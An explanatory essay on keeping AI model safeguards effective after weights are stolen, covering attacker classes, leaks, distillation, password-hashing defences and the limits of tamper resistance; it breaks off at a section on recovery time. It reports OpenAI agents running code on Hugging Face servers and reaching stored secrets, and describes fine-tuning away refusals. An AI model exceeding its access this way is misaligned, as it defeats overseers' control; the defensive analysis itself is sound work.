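# Designing AI model safeguards that still hold after the weights are stolen

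## What a thief gets with a model's weights, and how likely the theft is

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned during training. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model and alter it. Most leading developers keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access over the internet, so customers can send requests and receive answers without getting a copy of the weights. This gives the developer a good deal of control over how people use the model, as long as no one else gets the weights.

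Computer security has an older version of the same problem. Attackers regularly steal the databases where websites store data about their users' passwords, so engineers design these databases so that a stolen copy takes a lot of time and computing power to exploit. They follow a rule called "assume breach", which requires a system to limit the damage even after an attacker gets in. The safeguards on AI models mostly don't do this. Whether developers could build ones that do depends first on what a thief obtains and who the thief is likely to be.

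### How training produces the weights

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns the tokens into numbers and uses a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. The weights are the multipliers and added constants in that calculation. The largest models' weights take up terabytes of storage.

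Training starts from random weights. In the first phase, pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, and at each position a program compares the prediction with the token that really came next. The error, or loss, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the right token. A model that gave it a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3, and one that gave it 0.5 has a loss of 0.7. The program averages the loss over a batch of examples and works out, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Then it shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

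new weight = old weight − *η* × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

Here *η*, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the shift. Real training software uses a refined version of this rule, but the principle is the same. Each update is computed on one batch and is called a step. Over very many steps, the model learns grammar, facts and programming, along with any dangerous knowledge in the text.

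Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a much smaller set of examples. It uses the same arithmetic as the original training but far fewer steps. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, and to teach the assistant what not to answer. In refusal training, they train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or use a program that scores refusals above compliance, until the model declines such requests by itself.

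Weights are worth stealing because they let a thief run a model without paying to train it, which is by far the larger expense. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the standard study on the subject, by the American research institute RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Generating a thousand tokens with finished weights cost less than half a cent. The thief also needs the model's architecture, meaning the layout of the calculation, but that is much less information, more people inside the company know it, and an expert might infer it from the structure of the weights.

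### Safeguards inside the weights and around the model

Refusal training and unlearning both change a model's weights, so every copy of the weights includes those changes. Unlearning is training that tries to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, such as how to make a virus more dangerous.

Other safeguards are programs and procedures that the developer runs outside the model. An input filter checks each request before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the answer before it reaches the user. Monitoring looks for patterns across many requests, such as a customer who splits a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts. The developer can then ban the account.

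A thief who copies the weights to another computer leaves all of these safeguards behind. The thief doesn't need to defeat the filters, because they aren't running on the new machine. The developer also can't correct a mistake, since it can't retrain the stolen copy, withdraw it or see how it is being used. Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, made this point in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024). Nevo expected little more from safeguards inside the weights, because fine-tuning can remove them. Still, any protection that outlasts a theft has to be in the weights or in something they need to run.

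### Why the evidence comes from open-weight models

Researchers can run experiments on open-weight models, which anyone can download, that they could not openly run on a stolen frontier model. Users of open-weight models hold exactly what a thief would hold, and the safeguards that surround a model on its developer's servers are missing in both cases. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that people are less able to monitor a model's use when it runs locally than when customers reach it through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the developer's servers. A research team can try to strip a safeguard from an open-weight model, record how many steps and dollars that took, and publish the result.

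A stolen model is only partly comparable to a published one. A published model comes with documentation and many users who share tools and altered versions. A thief may have one copy and no documentation, and cannot ask for help in public. The need for secrecy also makes hardware harder to get. The NTIA observes that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal measures such as take-down requests are more effective. This would hamper a criminal gang with a terabyte-sized model much more than a government with its own data centres.

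A thief would presumably take the strongest model available, which may be more dangerous than any model its developer would publish. A state could also put far more money and skill into removing the safeguards than the academic teams behind most published attacks. If a safeguard on an open-weight model fails against a small team, it will very probably fail against a state, but surviving the small team is a much weaker test than an attack by a state.

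### Who might steal weights, and how

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and national security agencies, and sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which is the protection a system needs to stop most operations of that class. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo gave rough budgets for a single operation.

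| Class of attacker | People and money for one operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Dozens of people and up to $1 million, or an employee who already has access | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber institutions, mostly states | Hundreds of people, up to $10 million | SL4 |
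| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | Possibly thousands of people and $1 billion | SL5 |

The most capable countries can mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, so an attack at that level on an AI company would be routine for them.

RAND lists 38 routes to the weights in nine groups. Many are common hacking methods, such as exploiting unpatched software, stolen passwords, badly configured access controls, or a forgotten second copy on a less secure machine. Others involve compromising suppliers, bribing or extorting staff, or gaining physical entry, up to an armed break-in. The tools can be cheap; for example, a $180 USB cable gives an outsider remote control of the computer it plugs into. Attackers have already used most of these routes against real targets, though the experts were unsure how feasible the AI-specific ones are. A company has to defend against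 all nine groups, because an attacker needs only one opening.

Insiders are particularly hard to guard against. Nevo gave the example of a company where 50 employees can read the weights and the company is 98% sure of each one. The chance that none of them leaks is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one does is about 64%. This assumes that the employees act independently and that each has a 2% chance of leaking, and a real company might have better grounds for trust. Still, the calculation explains why reducing the number of people with access comes so early in RAND's recommendations.

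Each security level includes the requirements of the one below it and adds more inconvenience. At SL2, the weights are kept only on servers, never on staff laptops. SL3 adds two independent layers of security and an interface through which authorised staff can use the weights without being free to copy them. SL4 requires four layers, plus hardware that caps how fast data can leave the store. Such a cap makes theft slow because the weights are so large. One terabyte would take eleven and a half days to leave through a link capped at one megabyte per second, long enough for somebody to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought these caps extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

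SL5 calls for eight layers of security and, except for the copies that serve customers, storage on a network with no connection to the outside world. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. The experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but hardly at all about the top of the scale. A few held that SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while some thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Nevo thinks that known breaches refute the first view and that the second is somewhat overstated, since states have failed to get some secrets they wanted.

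### Where the leading laboratories stand

The most recent public estimate, in the 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the leading AI companies broadly at SL3. That would mean they can disrupt criminal syndicates and insiders but not states' better-resourced operations. It would also be a modest improvement on February 2024, when Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, guessed that most laboratories were between SL2 and SL3 (*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish 2024).

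Estimates for individual companies have been less favourable. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an earlier essay, accepted Google DeepMind's statement that it met SL2, guessed that OpenAI was slightly above that, and called xAI's claim to be secure against motivated non-state attackers very implausible. Only Anthropic had said it wanted to protect its weights from states, and the essay judged that it was not on track to do so in time. The speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that weights are sometimes still kept on researchers' laptops, a practice that would fail SL2.

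All of these are outsiders' judgements. The companies publish little about their defences, and RAND offers its levels as guidance, with no procedure for certifying that a company meets them. But none of these outsiders places any laboratory at SL4, the first level meant to stop governments as well as criminals.

Attackers have meanwhile improved. In RAND's scheme, OC3 attackers differ from less capable ones partly because they have a supply of zero-days (software flaws still unknown to the software's maker). AI agents can now find new vulnerabilities on their own, according to *The AI Security Landscape*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry association. If that ability spreads, attackers with OC2 budgets may get OC3 tools, in which case RAND's 2024 estimates would be too optimistic.

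AI agents can also be a threat from inside, though RAND's class of insiders included only human employees. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 production servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets. Such secrets are typically passwords and access keys, which an intruder needs to move between systems.

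### Known leaks and thefts

As of early December 2026, no laboratory or government had publicly confirmed that a leading laboratory's closely guarded weights had been stolen. The known cases are leaks of models that their owners were not guarding closely.

The first leak was of Llama, a language model that Meta developed in 2023 and that was at or near the frontier at the time. Meta was giving the weights to almost anyone who asked and planned to publish them, but someone with access put them online early. In 2024, an employee of one of the French company Mistral's customers anonymously uploaded Mistral's model Miqu to Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive suggested, half-jokingly, that the uploader might credit the company. Nevo doesn't regard either leak as a serious security event, but both were irreversible, and the Llama leak showed early on that guardrails trained into a model can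 be removed.

Leading laboratories have been broken into too, though there are no reports that weights were stolen. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access meant for a contractor, on the day of the model's limited release. This kind of access lets intruders use the model, but the weights can stay on the company's servers, and the company can revoke the access.

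The absence of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has occurred. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing to reveal the theft. RAND reports that most advanced intruders who establish themselves in a network stay there for years before they are discovered, and many of its national security interviewees said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of never became public. These findings don't give a yearly probability of theft, but they suggest that a laboratory at SL3 should expect to keep out amateurs and most criminals, and should not count on keeping out a capable state that has made its weights a priority.

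### Distillation is a different kind of copying

Much of the public discussion of stolen AI in 2026 has been about distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee that companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, as Google does for its Gemini Flash series, and that academics distil commercial models for research. The dispute is over competitors who distil models in bulk and against the terms of use.

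In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies allegedly sent their requests through APIs, cloud providers and a grey market of proxies, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Uren's *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026).

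These accusations are about distillation, in which a customer, however dishonest, collects a model's answers without ever holding its weights. The distiller must supply another model and pay to train it, and the result is an imitation. A White House memorandum of April 2026 conceded that such copies do not reproduce the full abilities of the American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The article itself blurs the difference between distillation and weight theft. It describes foreign entities "cracking into" American networks to extract models, but the passage it quotes from the memorandum is about distillation. RAND also blurs the difference a little by counting distillation among its 38 routes, because its study covers mimicry of a model as well as theft.

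During distillation, the developer's filters and monitoring still work. The advisory relies on them when it recommends that developers detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share intelligence with other companies. These measures do not work against a thief who runs the weights privately. Safeguards in the original weights, however, do not constrain the distiller's new model, which refuses only what its new owner trains it to refuse. A method that made weights resist fine-tuning could therefore be fully effective against thieves without doing anything to stop distillation.

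## How password storage is designed to survive a stolen database

A stolen password database, like a stolen set of weights, is beyond its owner's control. Engineers have worked on this problem since the 1960s, and they added most parts of today's design after someone found a way around the earlier ones.

### Plain-text files and one-way hashing

Early multi-user computers kept everyone's passwords in an ordinary file and relied on the operating system to stop people reading it. Morris and Thompson (1979), in *Password Security*, explained why they stopped using this method in Unix, the Bell Laboratories operating system. They gave an example from the early 1960s involving CTSS, a shared computer at MIT. One administrator was editing the password file while another was editing the daily message shown to users at login. A software error swapped the two temporary files, and for a time every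 terminal printed the whole password file when a user logged in.

Less obvious leaks were a more serious problem. Administrators had to back up the computer's files, and anyone who obtained the backup tape could read everything on it. Privileged users could copy the password file. If administrators knew of a leak, they could make everyone choose a new password, but they would very likely never notice it. Morris and Thompson concluded that nobody could reliably keep such a file secret.

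The remedy was to stop storing passwords. When a user chooses a password *p*, the system runs it through a function *H* that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. It stores the output *H*(*p*), called a hash, and discards the password. At each later login, it hashes what the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. The computer scientist Maurice Wilkes had already described the idea in a 1968 book.

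The first Unix version used a program that imitated the M-209, a cipher machine from the Second World War. Anyone with the key to an M-209 message can easily decipher it, but working out the key from a message and its enciphered form is much harder. Morris and Thompson therefore used the password as the key and enciphered a fixed constant with it. A thief who read the file would know the constant and its enciphered form but would still have to work out the password.

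The designers of Unix wanted a password system that didn't depend on keeping the password file or the program secret, so they let every user read the file. This was a strict form of the assume-breach rule, because every user already had the file a thief would otherwise have to steal.

### Guessing offline

A thief who cannot reverse the hash function can still guess a password, hash it and look for a match in the stolen file. This is an offline attack, since it needs no further contact with the website. *A Future-Adaptable Password Scheme* (Provos and Mazières, 1999) contrasts it with online guessing at the login page, which a website can detect and slow down. Against an offline attack, the only protection left is the amount of computation each guess requires.

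Testing a guessed password took little computing time from the start. Morris and Thompson needed 1.25 milliseconds per guess on a PDP-11/70, a minicomputer of the 1970s. At that speed, the machine could try every string of five lower-case letters in four hours, every string of six in 107 hours, and every word in a 250,000-word dictionary in five minutes.

Users also chose passwords that were easy to guess. Morris and Thompson collected 3,289 passwords that people had chosen freely, and 86% were very short, were simple strings, or appeared in dictionaries or lists of names. The five-minute dictionary search alone found about a third of the passwords.

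Replacing the passwords users choose with random ones helps only if the new passwords really are random. One installation issued its users passwords of eight letters and digits, and trying every such string would have taken a PDP-11/70 112 years. But the program that generated the passwords had only 32,768 possible starting values, so it could produce at most 32,768 different passwords. A friendly user tried them all in about a minute of machine time and found every password on the system.

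### Salts

With plain hashing, an attacker can hash a guess such as "password" once and check the result against every user in the file, and against files stolen from other computers. An attacker can also do the hashing before the theft and keep the results in a table. Defuse Security used a table of 15 billion hashes on the password hashes that leaked from the networking site LinkedIn in 2012. Each lookup took a fraction of a second on an ordinary hard disk.

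Morris and Thompson addressed this with a salt, a random number that the system picks for each new password. The system appends the salt *s* to the password *p* before hashing and stores both *s* and *H*(*p*, *s*), so two users with the same password almost always have different hashes. A precomputed table would need an entry for every combination of password and salt, which makes it impractically large if there are enough possible salts.

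The thief gets the salt along with the hash, so salting does not slow down guessing one particular user's password. It slows down attacks on many users at once, because the thief must compute a fresh hash of each guess for every different salt. Early Unix salts had 12 bits, which allowed only 4,096 values. In a modern database of 177 million accounts, about 43,000 users would share each value. With a much longer salt, practically every account has its own, and testing one guess on a million accounts takes a million hashes.

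### Deliberately slow hashing

Logging in takes one hash, but guessing a password may take billions, so a designer can hinder attackers by making the hash function slow. A user will hardly notice a delay of a tenth of a second, but the same delay on every guess slows an attacker greatly. Security engineers call the work that a design requires for each attempt its work factor.

Morris and Thompson replaced their M-209 program with DES, a cipher that was slow in software, and ran it 25 times for each password. Chips that computed DES about a thousand times faster were already on sale. To keep attackers from using them, Morris and Thompson made the salt alter one of the cipher's internal tables, which the chips could not change because it was wired in. An attacker could still have ordered a custom chip, but only at great expense.

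The weakness of this function, called crypt, was that the amount of computation it required was fixed. In 1976 a computer could evaluate it fewer than four times a second. By 1999 a fast workstation could do so more than 200,000 times a second, partly because chips had improved and partly because the cryptographer Eli Biham had found a way to compute many DES encryptions side by side. His method greatly sped up testing millions of guesses, but it didn't make an ordinary login any faster.

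Provos and Mazières designed a replacement, bcrypt, with an adjustable amount of computation. The administrator sets a number *c*, and the function repeats its slowest part 2^*c* times, so raising *c* by one doubles the work. The system stores *c* with each hash and can use a higher value for new passwords as computers get faster. A higher *c* also makes logging in slower, so the administrator can raise it only as far as users will tolerate the wait.

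They also worked out what the best possible password function could achieve. Let *R* be the probability that a user has picked the single most popular password. If one evaluation of the function costs *F* and the attacker can afford total work *A*, the attacker gets about *A*/*F* guesses, and

chance of success ≤ (*A*/*F*) × *R*, approximately.

A slower function raises *F*, which reduces the number of guesses an attacker can make. It has no effect on *R*, which depends on how people choose passwords. If one user in a hundred picks the same password, a single guess will open one account in a hundred, however slow the function is.

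### Why memory blunts special-purpose hardware

In *Stronger Key Derivation via Sequential Memory-Hard Functions* (2009), the software developer Colin Percival pointed out that an attacker can compute a slow function for less money than the website can by using a different kind of computer. He measured the cost of an attack as the price of the hardware multiplied by the time it runs. Most of an ordinary processor's area goes to caches and control circuits that make it good at many different jobs. An attacker who orders a custom chip can leave these out and fill the space with small hashing circuits that all work at once. Bcrypt needs only about four kilobytes of memory, so each circuit can be small.

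Percival's solution was to make every guess need a lot of memory as well as time. Memory takes up chip area, so each hashing circuit becomes much larger and fewer fit on a chip. Alwen, Chen and colleagues observe in *Scrypt is Maximally Memory-Hard* that memory, unlike computation, costs about the same on any hardware, so a custom design saves little. The website already owns plenty of memory and uses it for only a moment at each login.

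The central part of Percival's function, scrypt, works in two stages. First, it repeatedly hashes a value derived from the password and salt, storing *N* successive results in a list. Then it takes another *N* steps. In each step, it uses the current value to choose an entry from the list, mixes that entry into the value, and hashes the result. Nobody can tell which entry comes next until the previous step is complete, so the whole list has to be ready.

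An attacker could save memory by storing only some of the entries, but would then have to recompute the missing ones each time the function used them. Percival proved, for an idealised hash function, that this doesn't substantially reduce the product of memory and time, which still grows in proportion to *N*². Doubling *N* therefore doubles the user's wait and makes an attack with custom hardware about four times as expensive.

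Percival estimated the price of hardware that could find a random password of eight printable characters in an average of one year. The estimate was $130,000 for bcrypt and $4.8 million for scrypt when each function was set to take no more than a tenth of a second at login. It rose to $4.3 million for bcrypt and $19 billion for scrypt when each took three to four seconds. These figures assume chip prices from around 2002, and Percival warned that they could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, so the ratios between the functions are more informative than the dollar amounts.

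Argon2, a later memory-hard function, won the Password Hashing Competition in 2015. It lets the administrator set the amount of memory, the number of passes over it and the number of parallel threads separately. In scrypt, the password determines which parts of memory are read, so a hostile program on the same machine might learn something about the password by observing the pattern. To avoid this, one version of Argon2 reads memory in an order that does not depend on the password. Another version combines password-dependent and password-independent reads.

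### What slow hashing buys

Suppose a user's password consists of four words drawn at random from a list of 1,024. There are 1,024⁴ = 2^40 possibilities, or about 1.1 trillion, all equally likely. If the website used a fast hash and the thief can make 10 billion guesses a second, trying them all takes

2^40 ÷ 10,000,000,000 ≈ 110 seconds.

With a slow hash that allows 10,000 guesses a second, it takes

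2^40 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 110 million seconds ≈ 3.5 years.

On average, the thief will find the password halfway through the search. The table shows how long a complete search takes at both speeds for this password, a weaker one and a stronger one.

| Password | 10 billion guesses a second | 10,000 guesses a second |
|---|---|---|
| One of the million most common | 0.0001 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Four random words (2^40 possibilities) | 110 seconds | 3.5 years |
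| Six random words (2^60 possibilities) | 3.7 years | 3.7 million years |

Slowing an attacker's guesses by a factor of a million protects passwords as much as adding two random words to each one. The slowdown makes no practical difference for common passwords, because attackers try those first. "123456", which would be among any attacker's first guesses, appeared 1,135,936 times in the leaked LinkedIn data, according to The Register (2016).

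Both speeds are realistic for a single graphics card. Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* reports measurements of Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card. The card computed 10.0 billion hashes a second with SHA-512, a fast general-purpose function, and 219.5 billion with MD5, an older one. At the MD5 rate, the four-word password would last five seconds.

The same card managed 304,800 bcrypt hashes a second, much faster than the slow rate in the example, because the standard benchmark sets bcrypt's work factor to 5, or only 32 repetitions. In *RTX 5090 Bcrypt speeds*, forum user maxdha (2025) reported about 9,900 guesses a second from each card at a work factor of 10, or 1,024 repetitions. Specialised AI chips would not speed this up, because Nvidia's H200, which costs about $30,000, was slower than the gaming card on every function tested.

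A richer attacker could buy a thousand cards and finish the 3.5-year search in just over a day. But with salts, that search would give the attacker access to only one account, and they would have to start again for the next.

Most people's passwords are somewhere between "123456" and four random words in strength. The security company Kaspersky studied 231 million leaked passwords and found that an RTX 5090 graphics card could crack 48% of them in under a minute if a website stored them with MD5, according to Gadget Review's *Gaming GPUs Can Crack Your Passwords In Minutes*. With bcrypt at cost 10, the card would need about 42 years to make as many guesses as it makes in that minute. The weakest of these passwords would still be cracked almost at once, but slow hashing would protect many of the others from a thief with one card and a whole database to get through.

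### Keeping a secret outside the database

A pepper is a further defence that protects even common passwords. Whited (2021), in *Best practices for password hashing and storage*, defines it as a secret that a system adds to a password hash. Unlike a salt, it can be the same for many accounts, but the system must not store it with the hashes. A typical system computes the slow, salted hash, then puts the result through another function that takes the pepper as a secret key.

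A thief who has the database but not the key cannot test any guess, even "123456", because computing the stored value requires the key. The key is a random number too long to guess. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, describes guessing attacks as impractical while the key stays secret.

This protection works only if the thief doesn't also get the key. NIST recommends keeping the key in a hardware-protected area, such as a security module that performs calculations with it and does not release it. An intruder who takes over the login server might still be able to send password guesses to the module, but the attack would have to run on the website's own equipment, at the module's speed, and would end when the administrators removed the intruder.

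### Decoys and resets

None of these measures lets the website detect a theft. *Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) proposed a way to do so. The database would store, say, 20 hashes for each account, one of the real password and 19 of decoys that look like passwords. A separate computer, the "honeychecker", would store only a number from 1 to 20 for each account, marking which hash belongs to the real password.

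When someone logs in, the main system finds which of the 20 hashes matches and sends its position to the honeychecker. If the position is wrong, the honeychecker raises an alarm. An honest user who mistypes a password will rarely enter a decoy, so a match with a decoy almost certainly means that someone has stolen and cracked the file. A thief who steals only the honeychecker's list gets position numbers but no passwords.

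If the decoys are indistinguishable from real passwords, a thief who has cracked all 20 hashes has a 5% chance of choosing the right one, and a 0.25% chance of getting into two accounts without setting off an alarm. Imperfect decoys also help, since a thief who could pick out the real password three times in four would have only about a 6% chance of entering ten accounts undetected. However, trying a stolen password on another website, such as the victim's email account, will not set off the alarm.

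Once a website learns of a theft, it can reset the passwords, so a thief who cracks a hash after that cannot use the old password to open the account. Delaying the thief by months or years is valuable because it gives the site time to do this. People who use the same password elsewhere are still at risk until they change it on every other site themselves.

### Two leaked databases

LinkedIn had hashed its passwords, but with SHA-1, a fast function, and without salts. The full list from the 2012 breach surfaced four years later, and the password-recovery firm KoreLogic (2016) analysed it. The list contained 177.5 million hashes, only 61.8 million of them distinct, because users with the same password had the same hash. KoreLogic cracked 65% of the list in about two hours on its own machines.

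LinkedIn's response to the 2012 theft made matters worse. The company first believed the thief had taken 6.5 million passwords. According to *LinkedIn confirms 2012 hack exposed 117M user passwords* (2016), it reset those and only advised its other users to change theirs. When a hacker offered 117 million users' details for sale in 2016, many of those users could have been using an exposed password for four years.

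Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, stored its passwords much more securely than that when hackers published its database in 2015. It used bcrypt at cost 12, or 4,096 repetitions. CIO's *Ashley Madison coding blunder made over 11 million passwords easy to crack* recounts that Dean Pierce, a security expert, tried a list of known passwords on the first 6 million hashes and cracked 4,000 in five days, less than 0.1%. The antivirus company Avast recovered 26,994 passwords in two weeks on its own equipment, and more than one user had chosen nearly all of them. Pierce and KoreLogic used different hardware, so this is not a controlled comparison, but that difference cannot plausibly account for most of the gap between 0.1% in five days and 65% in two hours.

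Then a group called CynoSure Prime read the site's leaked source code and found a way around bcrypt. For more than 15 million accounts, the database also held a login token that the site had computed from the password with MD5. The group could test password guesses against the MD5 token instead of the slower bcrypt hash. One member estimated that this was about a million times faster, according to The Next Web (2015).

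The site's programmers had corrected the code in June 2012, but the tokens for older accounts stayed in the database. CynoSure Prime told Fortune (2015) that it had cracked 11,542,930 of the passwords. Attackers only had to crack the weakest copy of each password in the database, so the site's use of bcrypt gave these users almost no protection.

### The current US standard

NIST SP 800-63B, whose fourth revision was issued in July 2025, sets the rules for US federal agencies' online services. It requires these services to store passwords in a form that resists offline attacks, using a salt of at least 32 bits and a suitable password-hashing scheme with a cost factor. A 32-bit salt has about 4.3 billion possible values, compared with 4,096 in early Unix.

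The cost factor should be as high as it can be without harming the website's performance, and should rise as computers improve. Avast said in 2015, according to Silicon Republic, that a graphics card could test about 50 of the bcrypt hashes from the Ashley Madison breach per second. At the same cost factor of 12, an RTX 5090 would test about 2,500 per second. Bringing the rate back down to 50 would require a cost factor of 17 or 18.

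NIST also recommends a pepper, and a website that uses one must store it separately from the hashes. NIST forbids websites from making users change their passwords at regular intervals, which was once common, but requires them to force a change when there is evidence that someone has compromised a password.

Other requirements deal with weak passwords, which hashing protects least. A password used alone must have at least 15 characters, and one used with a second proof of identity must have at least eight. The website must also compare each new password with a list of common and previously leaked ones, and reject any that match. NIST intends this list mainly as a defence against guessing at the login page, but it also rules out many passwords that a database thief would try first.

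## Where the password comparison holds for AI models and where it fails

Researchers have already used ideas from password storage and cryptography to deal with dangerous knowledge in AI. *Hashmarks* (2023) makes the password comparison explicitly, but applies it to test answers rather than weights. A test of dangerous knowledge needs an answer key, which may itself be dangerous. If the key holds only hashes, an examiner can hash a model's answer and look for a match without seeing the correct answer.

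*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) takes its definition of unlearning from the theory of encryption. An adversary receives either a model that has unlearned some material or a control model that never trained on it, and tries to tell which one it received. The unlearning succeeds if the adversary does only negligibly better than chance.

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, came closer to the assume-breach rule. They argued that developers should expect model weights to become generally accessible and, as a last layer of defence, make the weights themselves as harmless as possible. Like slow hashing, their method was meant to make misuse take a lot of effort.

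### The password design, part by part

| Part of the password design | Nearest counterpart for a model | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Not storing the secret | Data filtering, which leaves dangerous material out of the training data | Fairly well, but the model can't help honest users with that material either, and an attacker can teach it again |
| Work factor | Recovery time, the number of fine-tuning steps an attack needs | Partly, since an attacker pays the cost only once and nobody has proved a useful minimum |
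| Salt | Differences between copies of the weights | Badly, because every copy holds the same knowledge |
| Pepper | A key, held in hardware, that the weights need in order to work | Well in principle, but the hardware has to do far more work |
| Reset | Recalling the model | Not at all |

Data filtering resembles hashing in that a thief cannot read out what was never stored. But a password thief has no other source for the missing password, whereas a model thief can often find the missing material in a library and fine-tune the model on it. How long this takes depends on what else the model was trained on. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) points out that harmless training data can also support a harmful task. A model trained on a lot of ordinary biology may learn the rest quickly. The test in *Mirror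 Mirror* has the same limitation, because an attacker can fine-tune the control model too.

The equivalent of salting a password would be to make each copy of the weights different. A developer can do this without changing the model's answers. For example, where the calculation multiplies two sets of weights together, doubling one set and halving the other leaves the product the same. Such rescaling affects fine-tuning, because it alters how strongly each step moves the model. In one small model that had been through unlearning, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues found that it cut recovery from 280 fine-tuning steps to 25. But a thief can rescale weights as easily as a developer, and needs to succeed with only one copy.

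A pepper has a more promising counterpart. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) suggests cryptographic locks to prevent unauthorised changes to the weights. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also names hardware attestation, in which a chip proves what software it is running, as a possible route to real security. The practical difficulty is the amount of computation. A password server uses its pepper for one short calculation per login, but a model uses its weights for every token, so the protected hardware would have to run the whole model, or at least some part that a thief could not do without.

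### Models have to use what they know

A login server needs only a hash of the password because the user supplies the password each time. The examiner in *Hashmarks* likewise needs only a hash of the answer, because the model being tested supplies the answer.

Users expect a model to supply knowledge. To tell a vaccine researcher how a virus enters a cell, the model must hold the answer in its weights in a form its computation can use, so anyone who runs the weights can use it too. Data filtering avoids this problem only for knowledge that honest users can do without. Refusal training doesn't avoid it, because the knowledge stays in the weights.

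Honest users also limit how strong a safeguard can be, much as their patience at login limits the work factor of a password hash. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* sets four conditions for a successful defence:

- Resistance: harmful fine-tuning fails or costs more than the attacker can afford.
- Stability: the model still does harmless tasks about as well as before.
- Generalisation: the defence works against harmful examples that the developer did not have.
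- Trainability: honest users can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes.

The fourth condition is optional, because a model that nobody could fine-tune would still be safe from the attack. But many businesses and researchers want to adapt models to their own work, and a safeguard that stopped them would give them a reason to break it. This matters much less for a model that its developer never meant to publish. The developer could keep an ordinary version for its own fine-tuning, although it would have to protect that version from theft too.

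### Fine-tuning gives the attacker feedback

A thief who guesses "monkez" when the password is "monkey" learns only that the guess is wrong. The two hashes look unrelated, so the thief has to run the slow hash separately for each candidate, perhaps billions of times.

At every step of fine-tuning, the slope of the loss shows which way to move each weight, so an attacker doesn't have to search blindly and can get a long way in a hundred steps. To get the same protection as a slow password hash, a developer would need to make each step take an enormous amount of computation, and has no direct way to do so. A thief testing a guess against a bcrypt hash must compute bcrypt with the number of repetitions that the website chose. But a thief with a model's weights can use any training software and any update rule, so the developer controls only the weights from which the attack starts.

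### One attack serves every user

Salts force a password thief to crack each account separately, but removing a model's safeguards produces a new set of weights that anyone can copy and run with no further work. If the removal cost $1 million and a thousand people used the result, that would be $1,000 per person.

People who strip safeguards from open-weight models routinely share the results. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, reported about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards. Users can find them by searching for words such as "uncensored". Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that hundreds of stripped versions of gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, have appeared since its release. People who download these models don't need to know how to fine-tune.

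A state that stole a frontier model would probably not publish it. It would still have to defeat the safeguards only once to run as many copies as its hardware allowed, so the effort required would not grow with the scale of misuse.

### A stolen model cannot be reset

Resetting a cracked password makes it worthless, because its only use is to open an account. Instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous remain useful whatever the developer does, and no one can collect all the copies once they circulate. *The Open-Weight Problem* quotes a description of open weights as "modified arbitrarily, used without oversight, and spread irreversibly".

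A safeguard that only delays misuse is still useful. The essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that safeguards in the weights are best understood as a way to give other defences, such as a vaccine, time to be put in place. A website can reset every account within days of discovering a theft, but developing and stockpiling a vaccine can take years. The essay uses three years as an example of how long a safeguard might need to last.

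### A formal definition of recovery time

Percival could estimate the price of cracking a password because he knew what a thief had to compute and roughly how many times. A similar estimate for a model needs a precise measure of how long its safeguard lasts.

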